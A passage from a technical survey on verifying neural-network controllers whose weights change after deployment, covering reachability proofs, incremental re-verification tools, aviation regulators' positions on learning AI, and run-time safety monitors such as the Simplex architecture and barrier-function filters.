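A star only adds up multiples of its variables, so it cannot represent the product ab, and the tool has to enlarge the set. Since ab always lies between −1 and 1, the tool can replace it with a new variable c that has the same range, which gives 0.35a + 0.05c. The size of the state is then at most 0.40, and this bound is exact because a weight of 0.4 takes a state of 0.5 to 0.40. But the star also contains combinations of a and c that cannot occur. If a = 0, the state is zero and stays there, whereas the star includes every value from −0.05 to 0.05.

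The next step adds another variable, and the bound falls to 0.32. It keeps falling by 20 percent per step, so the loop is safe forever with any weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

The variable c does not record which b produced it, so the calculation allows the second step to use a different weight from the first. The proof therefore also covers a controller whose weight changes at every step, by any rule, as long as it stays between 0.4 and 0.6.

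In other loops, losing track of the weight makes a proof impossible. Take a loop with two states, p and q, in which an update raises one weight and lowers another by the same amount:

next p = 0.9(1 + b)q, next q = 0.9(1 − b)p,

with b between −0.5 and 0.5. If b is constant, two steps multiply each state by 0.81(1 − b²), so both states shrink towards zero. But suppose b alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, starting from p = 0 and q = 1. After one step p is 1.35, after two steps q is 1.82, and the growth continues. A tool that loses track of b has to allow for this alternation, so it cannot prove the loop safe for constant weights either.

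The same example shows a risk of updating a controller while it is running. The controllers with b = 0.5 and b = −0.5 are each stable, but switching between them is not. Verifying each version separately therefore does not cover a switch in the middle of a run, unless the state at that moment lies in the initial set for which the new version was verified.

A Taylor model can keep the product ab. In the small loop it gives 0.35a − 0.05ab after one step and 0.245a − 0.07ab + 0.005ab² after two. Because b stands for the same weight at every step, the tool can distinguish a constant weight from a changing one. But the polynomial gets longer with each step, and after k steps the state is 0.5a(0.7 − 0.1b)^k, which contains b to the power k. A tool that limits the degree has to move the higher terms into the remainder, which doesn't record how they depend on b.

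### What an update does to an existing proof

With weight w, the small loop is x(k+1) = (1.2 − w)x(k). The state never grows if 1.2 − w is between −1 and 1, that is, if w is between 0.2 and 2.2. The table shows what happens from the initial set [−0.5, 0.5] when an update replaces the original weight of 0.5.

| New weight | Factor per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | −1.0 | Safe forever |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | Safe forever |
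| 0.15 | 1.05 | Safe for 14 steps, can fail at step 15 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | Safe for 7 steps, can fail at step 8 |

The size of a weight change does not reliably indicate whether the loop will stay safe. Raising the weight by 1.7 keeps the loop safe, but lowering it by 0.35 makes it unsafe. This is clear in a loop with one weight because the safe range is known, but a proof for a single set of weights does not show how far, or in which direction, they could move before the loop became unsafe.

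Repeating the proof after an update can also miss the problem if the horizon is short. With w = 0.15, a tool that checks ten steps will correctly return "verified", and the loop can still fail five steps later. The original controller would have passed the same check, so a reader can't tell from the result alone that the update made the loop worse.

The time of the update matters too. If the loop runs for two steps with w = 0.5 and then switches to w = 0.1, the state is at most 0.245 at the switch, and a failure takes another 15 steps instead of 8. A new proof therefore has to start from the states the loop may be in when the update takes effect. If engineers install updates only between runs, those states are the usual initial set.

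### Weights as states

A tool can handle uncertain weights by treating them as additional states of the system. If the weights are unknown but constant, their rate of change is zero. In 2010, Tiwari similarly treated the weights as variables in his stability proofs for flight controllers. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, write that all previous work they knew of on verifying neural networks had assumed the networks were fixed.

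Letting the weights vary is difficult because there are so many of them. The cruise-control network has five inputs, five hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output. The first hidden layer has 100 weights and 20 biases, each of the next four has 400 weights and 20 biases, and the output layer has 20 weights and one bias. The network therefore has 1,821 parameters, while the plant it controls has six states.

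The table compares three controllers described earlier. The last two columns give the largest number of coefficients in a second-order polynomial, which is (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 for n variables.

| Controller | Plant states | Weights | Coefficients, plant states only | Coefficients, weights included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 2 × 16 neurons | 2 | 337 | 6 | 57,970 |
| Cruise control, 5 × 20 neurons | 6 | 1,821 | 28 | 1.7 million |
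| Racing car, 21 rays, 2 × 64 neurons | 4 | 5,633 | 15 | 15.9 million |

A server could store a few polynomials of this size, but the tool needs one for every neuron and must recompute them at every control step. Ivanov and colleagues found that Flow\* could handle a few hundred states. With weights included, the Mountain Car controller would be near that limit and the other two far beyond it.

Splitting the initial set, the usual remedy when the computed sets grow too large, does not help here. Halving the range of each of the Mountain Car controller's 337 weights would produce 2³³⁷ pieces.

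Second-order polynomials may also be too coarse. On each path from an input to the output, the cruise-control network multiplies six weights, one per layer. Any term in which three or more of these weights deviate from their expected values goes into the remainder.

An approach that takes less computation is to give each weight an interval instead of tracking its value as the star did in the small loop. This avoids the extra states, but the intervals widen quickly from layer to layer. Suppose that no value in the cruise-control network exceeds 1, that every weight has size 0.2 and that each weight and bias may be off by a small amount δ. The input of a neuron in the first layer may then be off by 6δ. In every later layer, the neuron's own weights and bias add 21δ, and the previous layer adds four times the possible error of one of its neurons. The possible error grows as follows.

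| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in multiples of δ | 6 | 45 | 201 | 825 | 3,321 | 13,305 |

If δ is one ten-thousandth, the computed command may be off by 1.3, more than the largest value allowed anywhere in the network. The true effect can be much smaller, because a shift in one neuron raises some values in the next layer and lowers others. But a tool that stores only intervals has to add up all the errors as if none of them cancelled.

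The problem becomes much smaller if only the last layer can change, a special case that Wei and Liu call fine-tuning. The cruise controller then has 21 variable weights and the Mountain Car controller has 17, similar to the 23 in the learning networks on NASA's F-15. No path contains more than one uncertain weight, so the weights do not multiply each other within a single pass through the network. They still multiply the uncertain values from the previous layer, and higher powers of the weights build up over many passes, as in the small loop.

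### The update rule and its data

Setting the weights' rate of change to zero models weights that are unknown but constant. If the controller learns, the model must also include its update rule, which depends on data that do not exist when the proof is made.

The small loop can show what such a proof needs. Suppose that at every step the controller receives an example of the right command for the current state, −vx, where v is the weight that would produce it. The controller then adjusts w to reduce the squared difference between its own command and the example. One step of gradient descent with learning rate γ gives

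w(k+1) = w(k) + γx(k)²(v(k) − w(k)).

The loop now has two states, x and w, and an unknown input v. If v can be anything, the loop cannot be proved safe. With γ = 1, x = 0.5 and w = 0.5, a single bad example with v = −1 lowers the weight to 0.125, which is outside the safe range.

Suppose instead that every example has v between 0.2 and 2.2 and that γ is at most 4. The size of x is at most 0.5 at the start, so γx² is at most 1, and the new weight lies between the old weight and v. The weight therefore stays in the safe range, which keeps x from growing. The same argument applies at every later step, so the loop remains safe while it learns.

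This proof needs both conditions. With γ = 10 and good examples of v = 2, the first update raises the weight from 0.5 to 4.25. The state goes from 0.5 to 0.35 on the first step and to −1.07 on the second, which is unsafe.

The proof now depends on a condition on the data instead of the weights, which may be no easier to guarantee. The examples come from sensors, other software or people, and errors are likely to be most common when something unusual has happened to the plant. An engineer could instead limit the weight to the range from 0.2 to 2.2, much as the F-15's software capped its weights, so that the proof no longer depends on the data. For a network with 1,821 weights, however, the engineer would have to find a safe range for all of them in combination, which brings back the problem of growing intervals.

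Learning methods can add further states. The racing-car controllers trained with TD3 had two critic networks, whose estimates determined how the controller's weights changed. If such a controller kept learning on the track, a proof about its weights would also have to include the critics' weights.

Another option is to verify in advance every network that learning could produce. Wei and Liu formulate this as requiring the network at every future time to satisfy all the output limits that may ever apply, for every input that may ever occur. They consider this computationally intractable and propose checking only the current network against the current requirement, before anything uses its output. Their requirements cover only the network, so a closed-loop proof would also have to include the plant.

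### What aviation regulators say about learning in operation

Regulators also separate controllers with fixed weights from those that keep learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024, according to its briefing slides (FAA, 2024). The roadmap distinguishes "learned AI", which stays the same in operation, from "learning AI", which continues to change. The agency avoids the terms "offline" and "online" because readers might think they refer to an internet connection.

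For learned AI, the developer demonstrates safety during design. The developer may collect data in service, train the system further and release an update, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often developers can update a system, and wants assurance methods for revisions to be "sufficient and proportional". The developer must also consider from the start the full range of conditions the product will meet in its lifetime. If conditions later move outside that range, the aircraft's continued operational safety programme handles the change, as it does for conventional systems.

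The FAA says it is "not possible to qualify each version" of a learning AI, so assurance has to address the learning process itself or be part of the system's operating environment. The agency regards such systems as a research topic. It warns that they may learn wrong or unrepresentative information and become less safe than when they entered service, and suggests that they may need new regulations, such as active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

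Fixed weights suit this system partly because aviation safety depends on a designer taking responsibility for the design. The FAA assigns this responsibility to the developer and never to the AI. A developer can test and sign off on a particular set of weights, but a controller that learns in flight may use weights that nobody has examined.

Fixed weights do not solve the problem of approval. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI but says its detailed guidance for software and complex hardware is not. That guidance requires engineers to trace each part of a design to a requirement, which they cannot do for the thousands of weights in a network. The agency says new methods may include criteria for choosing suitable formal methods, the family of techniques that includes closed-loop verification.

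The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a similar position in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The guidance covers offline learning where the model is "'frozen' at the time of approval". It excludes online learning, and also reinforcement learning, even if the weights are fixed afterwards. The Mountain Car and racing-car controllers would therefore have been outside its scope, however thoroughly they were verified.

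For the first applications, EASA also ruled out supervised-learning components at the two highest of the five assurance levels, which generally correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. A network that directly steers an airliner would presumably need one of those levels.

In November 2025, EASA moved from guidance towards rules by proposing detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. The proposed framework covers data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

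On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper for consultation. EASA says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. Adding reinforcement learning could bring into scope many of the controllers that researchers have verified. It does not by itself permit learning in operation, because developers can still fix the weights after training.

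In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) treats changes after deployment as something for people to control. The evidence it expects includes configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. It also suggests that authorities ask how an organisation will detect and manage falling performance and data drift, a gradual change in the data the system receives. The paper does not discuss systems that change their own weights.

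Industry standards were less advanced. According to EASA, a joint working group of the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE was still preparing a standard in March 2024. EASA planned to use that standard to complete its list of acceptable ways to meet its objectives. The FAA also wrote in its roadmap that the industry lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI.

### Do controllers need to learn in operation?

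The strongest practical argument for fixed weights is that developers can improve a controller without letting it learn in operation. They can collect data from many vehicles, train a new version, verify it and install it between runs. This takes time, but many of the changes a controller must handle are slow. If a motor loses power over months, for example, developers can wait a few hours for a new proof.

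A fixed controller can also stay safe under some changes in the plant. Suppose wear in the small loop raises the plant's growth factor from 1.2 to 1.8. With w = 0.5, the state grows by 30 percent per step and can exceed 1 at the third step. But a weight of 1.5 would be safe in both cases, since it gives factors of −0.3 and 0.3. An engineer who expects the wear can choose that weight in advance and prove it safe for the whole range.

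For a growth factor g and a weight w, the loop is safe forever only if g − w lies between −1 and 1, so a single weight can cover a range of growth factors at most 2 wide. If damage could raise the factor from 1.2 to 3.5, the undamaged plant would need a weight of at most 2.2 and the damaged plant a weight of at least 2.5. No fixed weight would be safe for both, so the controller would have to change.

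A controller could handle damage without learning if engineers prepared one network for each kind of damage and added a detector to switch between them. All the weights would then be fixed, but the proof would have to cover the switching. This works only for kinds of damage that someone foresaw and the detector can recognise in time.

Wei and Liu give examples where it is harder to prepare for every case in advance, such as a robot that adapts to unfamiliar tasks and a network that predicts how a car will move and adapts to its driver's personality. In the second example, a fixed network could treat all drivers alike or sort them into types, but the developers cannot collect data on a particular driver before meeting them.

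Sudden damage is the clearest argument for letting a controller learn in operation, because the controller has to respond before anyone can train and approve a new version. NASA's F-15 flights support both this argument and the regulators' concern that a system can learn something harmful. Learning raised the stability margins in one test and contributed to roll oscillations in another.

Fixed weights are a reasonable assumption when the plant changes slowly or within a range known in advance. When it changes rapidly and unpredictably, a proof for fixed weights does not help much, because the proof also relies on a model that no longer matches the plant. Repeating the proof after every update would require much faster tools. The F-15's software changed its weights every 0.0125 seconds, while the fastest proof of the cruise-control problem in 2026 took 0.12 seconds on a 64-core server, long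 enough for nine more updates.

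## Verifying again after the weights change

The simplest way to handle an update is to repeat the whole proof with the new weights. This is practical for occasional releases, because the old controller can stay in use until the new proof succeeds.

A full proof takes too long for a controller that learns at every control period. The quadrotor's controller in the 2026 competition runs every 0.1 seconds, but CORA's proof took 33 seconds, during which the controller could update 330 times. If an update takes effect mid-run, the tool would also have to predict the new proof's starting states 33 seconds ahead.

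Researchers have therefore tried to reuse parts of the old proof, or to make one proof that covers many versions of the network.

### Checking a network each time it changes

Wei and Liu propose checking each version of a network before use. They start from a standard method that splits the set of inputs into pieces. In their example, a small network receives an input between −5 and 3, and its output must lie between −2 and 12. Interval arithmetic on the whole input range gives outputs from 0 to 13, which is inconclusive. Splitting the range at −1 gives output ranges of 2 to 10 and 0 to 5, both within the limits. Computing output ranges during the search for suitable pieces takes up to 99.4 percent of the run time.

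The first shortcut, branch management, reuses the pieces into which the tool split the input set for the previous version of the network. The tool computes the output range of each piece with the new weights but skips the search for a way to split the set. It splits the input set again only if the old pieces stop working well.

Perturbation tolerance means verifying a network in advance for a range of possible weight updates. The tool replaces each weight with an interval around its current value, such as −2.1 to −1.9 for a weight of −2, and computes the output range of this interval network. After an update, the tool only has to check that every new weight is still inside its interval. If so, the earlier result remains valid. Wider intervals allow larger updates but give looser output ranges.

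If only the last layer changes, the tool can also use incremental computation. It stores the set of values that enter the last layer and recomputes only what follows.

Because an interval network takes time to build, Wei and Liu build the next one in the background. Suppose that building takes T seconds and that the weights need at least D seconds to leave their intervals, counted from the start of building. Each interval network is then usable for D − T seconds, so the tool has to start a new one at least that often. If T is as long as D, the weights may leave the intervals before the network is ready, and the method fails. (The paper's formula asks for fewer parallel processes when building takes longer, which must be a mistake.)

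The main experiment used a network that predicts a person's next three velocities from the last three. The network had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The predicted velocities and accelerations had to stay within limits. Wei and Liu updated the weights 100 times by gradient descent. The table gives the average time per update and the share of the input set that the tool could verify.

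| Weights that change | Method | Time (seconds) | Inputs verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | From scratch | 11.55 | 93.70% |
| All | Old pieces | 3.90 | 93.67% |
| All | Old pieces, weight intervals | 0.43 | 93.14% |
| Last layer | From scratch | 11.40 | 94.38% |
| Last layer | Old pieces | 3.94 | 93.69% |
| Last layer | Old pieces, weight intervals | 0.38 | 93.67% |
| Last layer | Old pieces, stored values | 0.47 | 93.69% |
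| Last layer | All three shortcuts | 0.12 | 93.67% |

The shortcuts made the check 27 times faster when all the weights changed and 94 times faster when only the last layer did. The speed-up shrinks when the weights change faster. On an image classifier, the checking time fell from 75 seconds to 8.

However, about 6 percent of the inputs remained unverified in every row, even when the tool verified from scratch. Wei and Liu's definition requires the property to hold for all inputs, so the tool did not complete a proof for these updates. The experiment therefore shows only how quickly the shortcuts reproduce a partial result.

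### What a closed loop would need in addition

These experiments include no plant, and not every shortcut would work equally well in a loop. If an update changes only the last layer, the stored values are valid for the first control period. But the new command changes the next state, so the first layer receives different inputs in the second period and the tool has to recompute everything.

Weight intervals extend better to closed loops. The earlier proof shows that the small loop is safe for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so it still holds if the weight changes within that range. In larger loops, the products of weights and states make the bounds in such proofs loose.

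The shortcuts would fit best with a control envelope, because then only the network has to be checked again when its weights change. But the cruise-control envelope contains squares and products, and Wei and Liu's method handles only linear limits.

### Reusing the splits and the middle of a proof

IVAN, the tool presented in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), also keeps the splits from an earlier proof, storing them as a tree. Each split divides a case in two, for instance by whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. In the paper's worked example, the verifier computed nine bounds. Four were too loose, so the verifier split each of those cases, and the other five proved the final cases.

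For an updated network, IVAN can start with the five final cases and skip the four that failed last time. It also removes splits that had hardly improved the bounds, which leaves only three bounds to compute in the example. IVAN uses the old tree only to choose where to split and computes every bound with the new weights, so a poor tree slows verification but cannot lead to a false proof.

A tree of this kind has one more final case than it has splits, so starting from the final cases can at most halve the number of bounds. Larger savings have to come mainly from better splits. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a proof from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu networks. The largest speed-up was 43-fold.

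An earlier tool, FANC, described in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022), reuses part of a proof. It looks for a template, a region of values at a middle layer from which the remaining layers always give a correct output. To verify a new version of the network, FANC adapts the template to the new weights and then analyses only the layers before it. If the set of values reaching the middle layer lies inside the template, the proof is finished.

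Suppose a neuron computes 5x₁ + 5x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4. Its value lies between 1.5 and 2.5. If an update changes the first weight to 6, the upper end rises to 2.6. FANC makes its templates as large as it can, so the new range may still fit inside one.

FANC was designed for versions of an image classifier that store the weights less precisely (quantization) or remove some of them (pruning). The median speed-up was 1.55 times for quantized networks and 1.48 times for pruned ones, with a maximum of 4.1 times.

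*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, which uses IVAN's tree to look first at the cases most likely to contain a violation. On 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks, Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when a violation existed and about equally fast when the property held. Olive could therefore help a system that has to reject bad updates quickly.

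Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that reusing templates without checking whether they help can slow verification down. In one test with 750,000 queries about a digit classifier, an existing method that used boxes could apply its templates in only 29 percent of cases and gained 2 percent in speed. Their own tool, which automatically chooses the layers for the templates and omits templates that are unlikely to help, could apply them in 92 percent of cases and gained 40 percent in speed.

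*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a solver that stores combinations of neuron states it has ruled out and reuses them to check the same network against related properties or input sets. In a closed loop, this might help from one control period to the next. After a weight update, reusing the stored combinations would not be safe without further checks, because the new weights can make a ruled-out combination possible.

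All these speed-ups apply only to analyzing the network. In the racing-car study, that analysis took 5 to 12 percent of the verification time, so eliminating it would have shortened verification by at most 12 percent.

### Carrying a closed-loop proof over to a new network

Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024) include the plant in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, where they aim to bound how far the loop with the new network can drift from the loop with the old one. If the old loop's reachable set is farther than this bound from the unsafe states, the new loop is safe too.

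If two networks start controlling a system from the same state, their commands differ slightly in the first control period, so they receive different states in the second. A bound on how much their outputs differ for the same input therefore doesn't cover the second period. Habeeb and colleagues instead require that when the inputs differ by at most δ, the outputs differ by at most Lδ + ε, for some numbers L and ε.

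An existing network verifier can check this condition. The group joins the two networks into one larger network that takes an input for each and returns the sizes of the input difference and the output difference. ReLUs can compute these sizes because |a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

For a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), the states of the two loops after k steps then differ by at most

‖B‖ε(1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)), where r = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L.

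For example, if the weight in the small loop falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the condition holds for states between −1 and 1 with L = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, and r is 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6.

| Step | Old loop, largest state | Bound on the difference | Resulting bound on the new loop | New loop, true largest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.505 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.516 | 0.688 | 0.256 |
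| 4 | 0.120 | 0.926 | 1.046 | 0.205 |

The transferred proof shows safety for only three steps, although the new loop stays safe indefinitely. It stops there because the formula adds the sizes of the plant's and the controller's effects, as if the command could reinforce the state instead of opposing it. The first section's calculation, which used separate ranges for state and command, failed for the same reason.

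Habeeb and colleagues tested their method on networks trained to land a simulated rocket. They report that the check was feasible for these networks and that the loops stayed close together in practice.

### Leaving room for later versions

An engineer can instead make the original proof strong enough to cover later versions of the network. The engineer verifies the loop once, allowing any disturbance of size up to e to be added to each command. If N is the original network and N′ is a new one, the new controller's command in state x is N(x) plus the difference N′(x) − N(x). If the size of this difference is at most e in every state the proof covers, the proof already allows for it, and the new loop is safe.

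This method only requires comparing the old and new networks on the same input. The proof applies to the new loop directly, treating its controller as the old network plus a disturbance, so it doesn't depend on how far the two loops diverge.

In the small loop, the disturbed plant follows

x(k+1) = 0.7x(k) + d.

With e = 0.3, a state of size at most 1 leads to a next state of size at most 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so the loop stays safe forever. With e = 0.4, the bound rises from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.925 and 1.05, so the proof fails at the third step.

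A new weight w changes the command by (0.5 − w)x. For states between −1 and 1, this change is at most 0.3 in size if w lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The true safe range, from 0.2 to 2.2, is more than three times as wide. Raising the weight makes the controller push back harder, which is harmless up to 2.2, but a limit on the size of the change applies equally to changes in the right and wrong directions.

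A control envelope avoids this loss because it limits the command itself. In the small loop, it would allow any command u that keeps 1.2x + u between −1 and 1. Substituting u = −wx gives exactly the range from 0.2 to 2.2 for w.

The disturbance may differ at every step, so the proof also covers updates during a run. But engineers have to compare each version with the originally verified network, because small changes add up. Four updates of 0.1 each would raise the weight from 0.5 to 0.9, outside the permitted range.

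### Bounding the difference between two networks

Analysing the two networks separately gives a loose bound on the difference between their outputs. Suppose an update raises the weight in the small loop from 0.5 to 0.6. For states between −1 and 1, the old command lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the new one between −0.6 and 0.6. These ranges alone guarantee only that the two commands differ by at most 1.1, which is well above the limit of 0.3, although the true difference is at most 0.1.

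*ReluDiff* (2020) describes a way to track the difference itself through the layers. Let z be the values in one layer of the old network and z + δ those in the new one, and suppose the update changes the next weight matrix from W to W + C. Leaving out biases, the inputs to the next layer then differ by

(W + C)δ + Cz.

Both networks receive the same input, so δ starts at zero. If the networks are identical, C is also zero and the difference stays zero in every layer. In the small loop, only the weights after the ReLUs change, and this calculation gives the exact bound of 0.1.

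A ReLU never increases the difference between two values, but its effect on that difference is harder to bound tightly when its input may change sign. If the final bound is too loose, the tool splits the input that affects the difference most, which may not be the one that affects the output most.

Weight intervals give loose bounds because they must cover any small change to the weights. After an update, the tool can use the actual changes, so some of them can cancel in the calculation.

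Habeeb and colleagues also mention StarDiff, which uses geometric sets, and a method based on logic solvers. All these tools analyse the networks in isolation, which is enough when the closed-loop proof already includes the disturbance.

### Proofs over a distribution of weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. A proof about such a network covers many possible weight values at once and gives a probability of success.

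*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) computes a guaranteed minimum probability that a closed loop reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. The Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, is a model of the plant learned from data. The controller is a fixed table of actions or an ordinary network.

The method divides the states into cells and works backwards from the last step. Cells in the goal get a probability bound of 1. For every other cell, the method draws weights from the distribution and widens each draw into a small box of weights. It uses interval arithmetic to check whether every state in the cell, with any weights in the box, leads to cells whose bound is at least some value v. The cell's bound is v times the total probability of the boxes that pass this check, times a factor for random noise.

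In the experiments, the noise factor was 0.99 for each state variable. With four variables, the combined factor is 0.96 per step, so the bound is at most 0.67 for a start that needs ten steps to reach the goal.

The task was to steer a point around obstacles by applying two forces. The plant model had one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The proof covered 50 steps and took six hours on 90 processor cores. For comparison, the group also computed controllers designed to maximise the guaranteed probability.

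| Course | Controller | Successful simulations | Average guaranteed probability | Cells with a guarantee above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Learned | 79% | 0.21 | 64% |
| V1 | Optimised for the guarantee | 94% | 0.79 | 81% |
| V2 | Learned | 81% | 0.19 | 48% |
| V2 | Optimised for the guarantee | 94% | 0.60 | 62% |
| Zigzag | Learned | 82% | 0.19 | 19% |
| Zigzag | Optimised for the guarantee | 100% | 0.71 | 91% |

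The learned controllers succeeded in about 80 percent of simulations, but their average guarantee was only about 0.2. Wicker and colleagues also found that the guarantee weakens as models get deeper. With 12 neurons per layer, the average fell from 0.81 for one layer to 0.62 for three. Drawing more weights raised the three-layer average to 0.87 but took 1.5 times as long.

Their calculation draws new weights at every time step, which could be misleading when applied to a controller. Suppose the weight in the small loop is 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability and the state starts at 0.5. With a weight of 0.1, the state grows by 10 percent per step and passes 1 at the eighth step, while a weight of 0.9 shrinks it by 70 percent per step. If the controller draws a new weight at every step, it fails within eight steps only if all eight draws are 0.1, which has a probability of 1 in 256. If it keeps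 the first weight it draws, the probability of failing within eight steps is 1 in 2.

Wicker and colleagues say that a 2021 method by Lechner and colleagues does put the random weights in the controller. That method verifies safety for an exactly known, noise-free plant, and its networks were about as small as those with 12 neurons per layer. To cover a controller that learns in operation, the weight distribution would also have to describe the weights that future updates will produce.

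## Letting the controller learn while a verified monitor can overrule it

The methods in the last section either analyse each new network or limit how much its weights can change. By contrast, a run-time monitor checks every command the network proposes, and if a command could take the plant out of a set of safe states, a trusted backup controller acts instead. Engineers prove properties of the monitor, the backup and the plant model but nothing about the network, so its weights can have any values and change at any time. The safety monitor on NASA's F-15 was a simpler safeguard of this kind.

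### The Simplex architecture

Seto, Sha and colleagues presented this design, called Simplex, in 1998 as a way to upgrade a control system safely while it runs. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to neural networks.

The design needs a recoverable region R, a set of safe states from which the backup controller's command always leads to another state in R. Before the network's command reaches the plant, a decision module predicts the state that command would produce one control period later. If that state lies in R, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over.

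Suppose the state is in R now. The module accepts the network's command only after checking that the next state will also be in R. Otherwise, the backup takes over and keeps the state in R. The same argument applies at every later step, so the loop never reaches an unsafe state. This doesn't depend on the network, so it holds for any weights, and it holds for any number of steps. To cover the motion between control steps, the module can compute all the states the plant may pass through during the period.

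In the small loop, the original controller with weight 0.5 can serve as the backup, because it shrinks every state by 30 percent. R is then the interval from −1 to 1, and the monitor accepts a command u if 1.2x + u lies in that interval. Suppose learning has lowered the network's weight to 0.1. Starting from 0.5, the state grows to 0.974 in seven steps. The eighth command would take it to 1.07, so the backup acts and brings it down to 0.68. If the network then regains control, the backup next acts at step 13. A weight of −100 would be just as safe, but the backup would then issue nearly every command.

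Phan and colleagues' main example is a simulated rover that drives to a target between obstacles. Its backup controller brakes as hard as possible, which stops the rover within 0.2 metres from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The rover must also stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the calculation adds a centimetre in case part of an obstacle sticks out between two sensor rays. At top speed, a state is therefore recoverable if the nearest sensor reading is at least 0.41 metres.

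*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) divides the work in the same way for path-following vehicles. The learned controller provides performance, while the backup and the decision module are responsible for safety and stability.

### Shields and barrier filters

A shield applies the idea to systems with finitely many states and actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the safety requirement in temporal logic, which can express rules about several time steps, such as a ban on choosing the same action in three consecutive states (*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). An algorithm builds the shield from the rule and a simplified model of the environment, and the shield replaces any action that would break the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents did at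 least as well as unshielded ones in all their experiments. The main drawback they name is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. For a car or an aircraft, whose states are continuous, this model also has to reduce the states to a finite number.

A control barrier function filter works with continuous states and usually changes the command as little as possible. The engineer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, and requires that dh/dt ≥ −αh for some positive number α. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it cannot fall at all, so the state stays inside. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) combines such conditions with performance goals in a small optimisation problem that the controller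 solves in real time. For a robot driving at speed v towards a wall a distance p away, h can be p, and the condition becomes v ≤ αp. With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but only at 0.5 metres per second when half a metre away. A Simplex monitor would let it drive at full speed until it had to brake hard to avoid the wall.

### Neural Simplex: retraining while the backup is in control

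In the original Simplex design, the backup kept control until someone switched the main controller back on. The design by Phan and colleagues returns control automatically and improves the network while the backup is in control.

While the backup is in control, the network continues to propose commands, which do not reach the plant. A simulation computes where each would have led after one step. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the weights, with a large penalty for commands that would have left the recoverable region. The weights change only during these periods, although the safety argument does not require this. The rover's network regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, a margin that prevents frequent switching back and forth. (The paper's general formula for this margin uses the largest distance to a state that triggers the backup, where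 it needs the smallest.)

The rover ran from 10,000 random starting states, and the backup took over in 456 of these runs. The backup was in control for 70,974 steps in total, with one update per step. Phan and colleagues then tested different versions of the network without the backup, each from the same 1,000 starting states.

| Network | Runs that would have needed the backup | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
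|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 20,000 online updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| After 50,000 online updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| After all 70,974 online updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| After 3 million more steps of initial training | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Online retraining was much more effective than longer initial training, probably because it concentrated on states near the switching boundary. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the table does not show how much retraining would help elsewhere. Even the final network would have needed the backup in 8 of 1,000 runs, so the monitor is still necessary.

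In the other two case studies, the group deliberately stopped the initial training early. A network trained to balance a pendulum on a cart left the recoverable region in 976 of 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward. The backup had intervened in only 28 of 2,000 runs, including one of the last 1,000.

The third network controlled an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the following 9,600. The paper reports only 61 updates in total, which is hard to reconcile with 250 interventions and an update at every step under the backup. The aim was to keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre, but the recoverable region, and therefore the guarantee, covers only the lower limit. This is because the backup stops the insulin, which protects against low glucose but can't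 correct high glucose.

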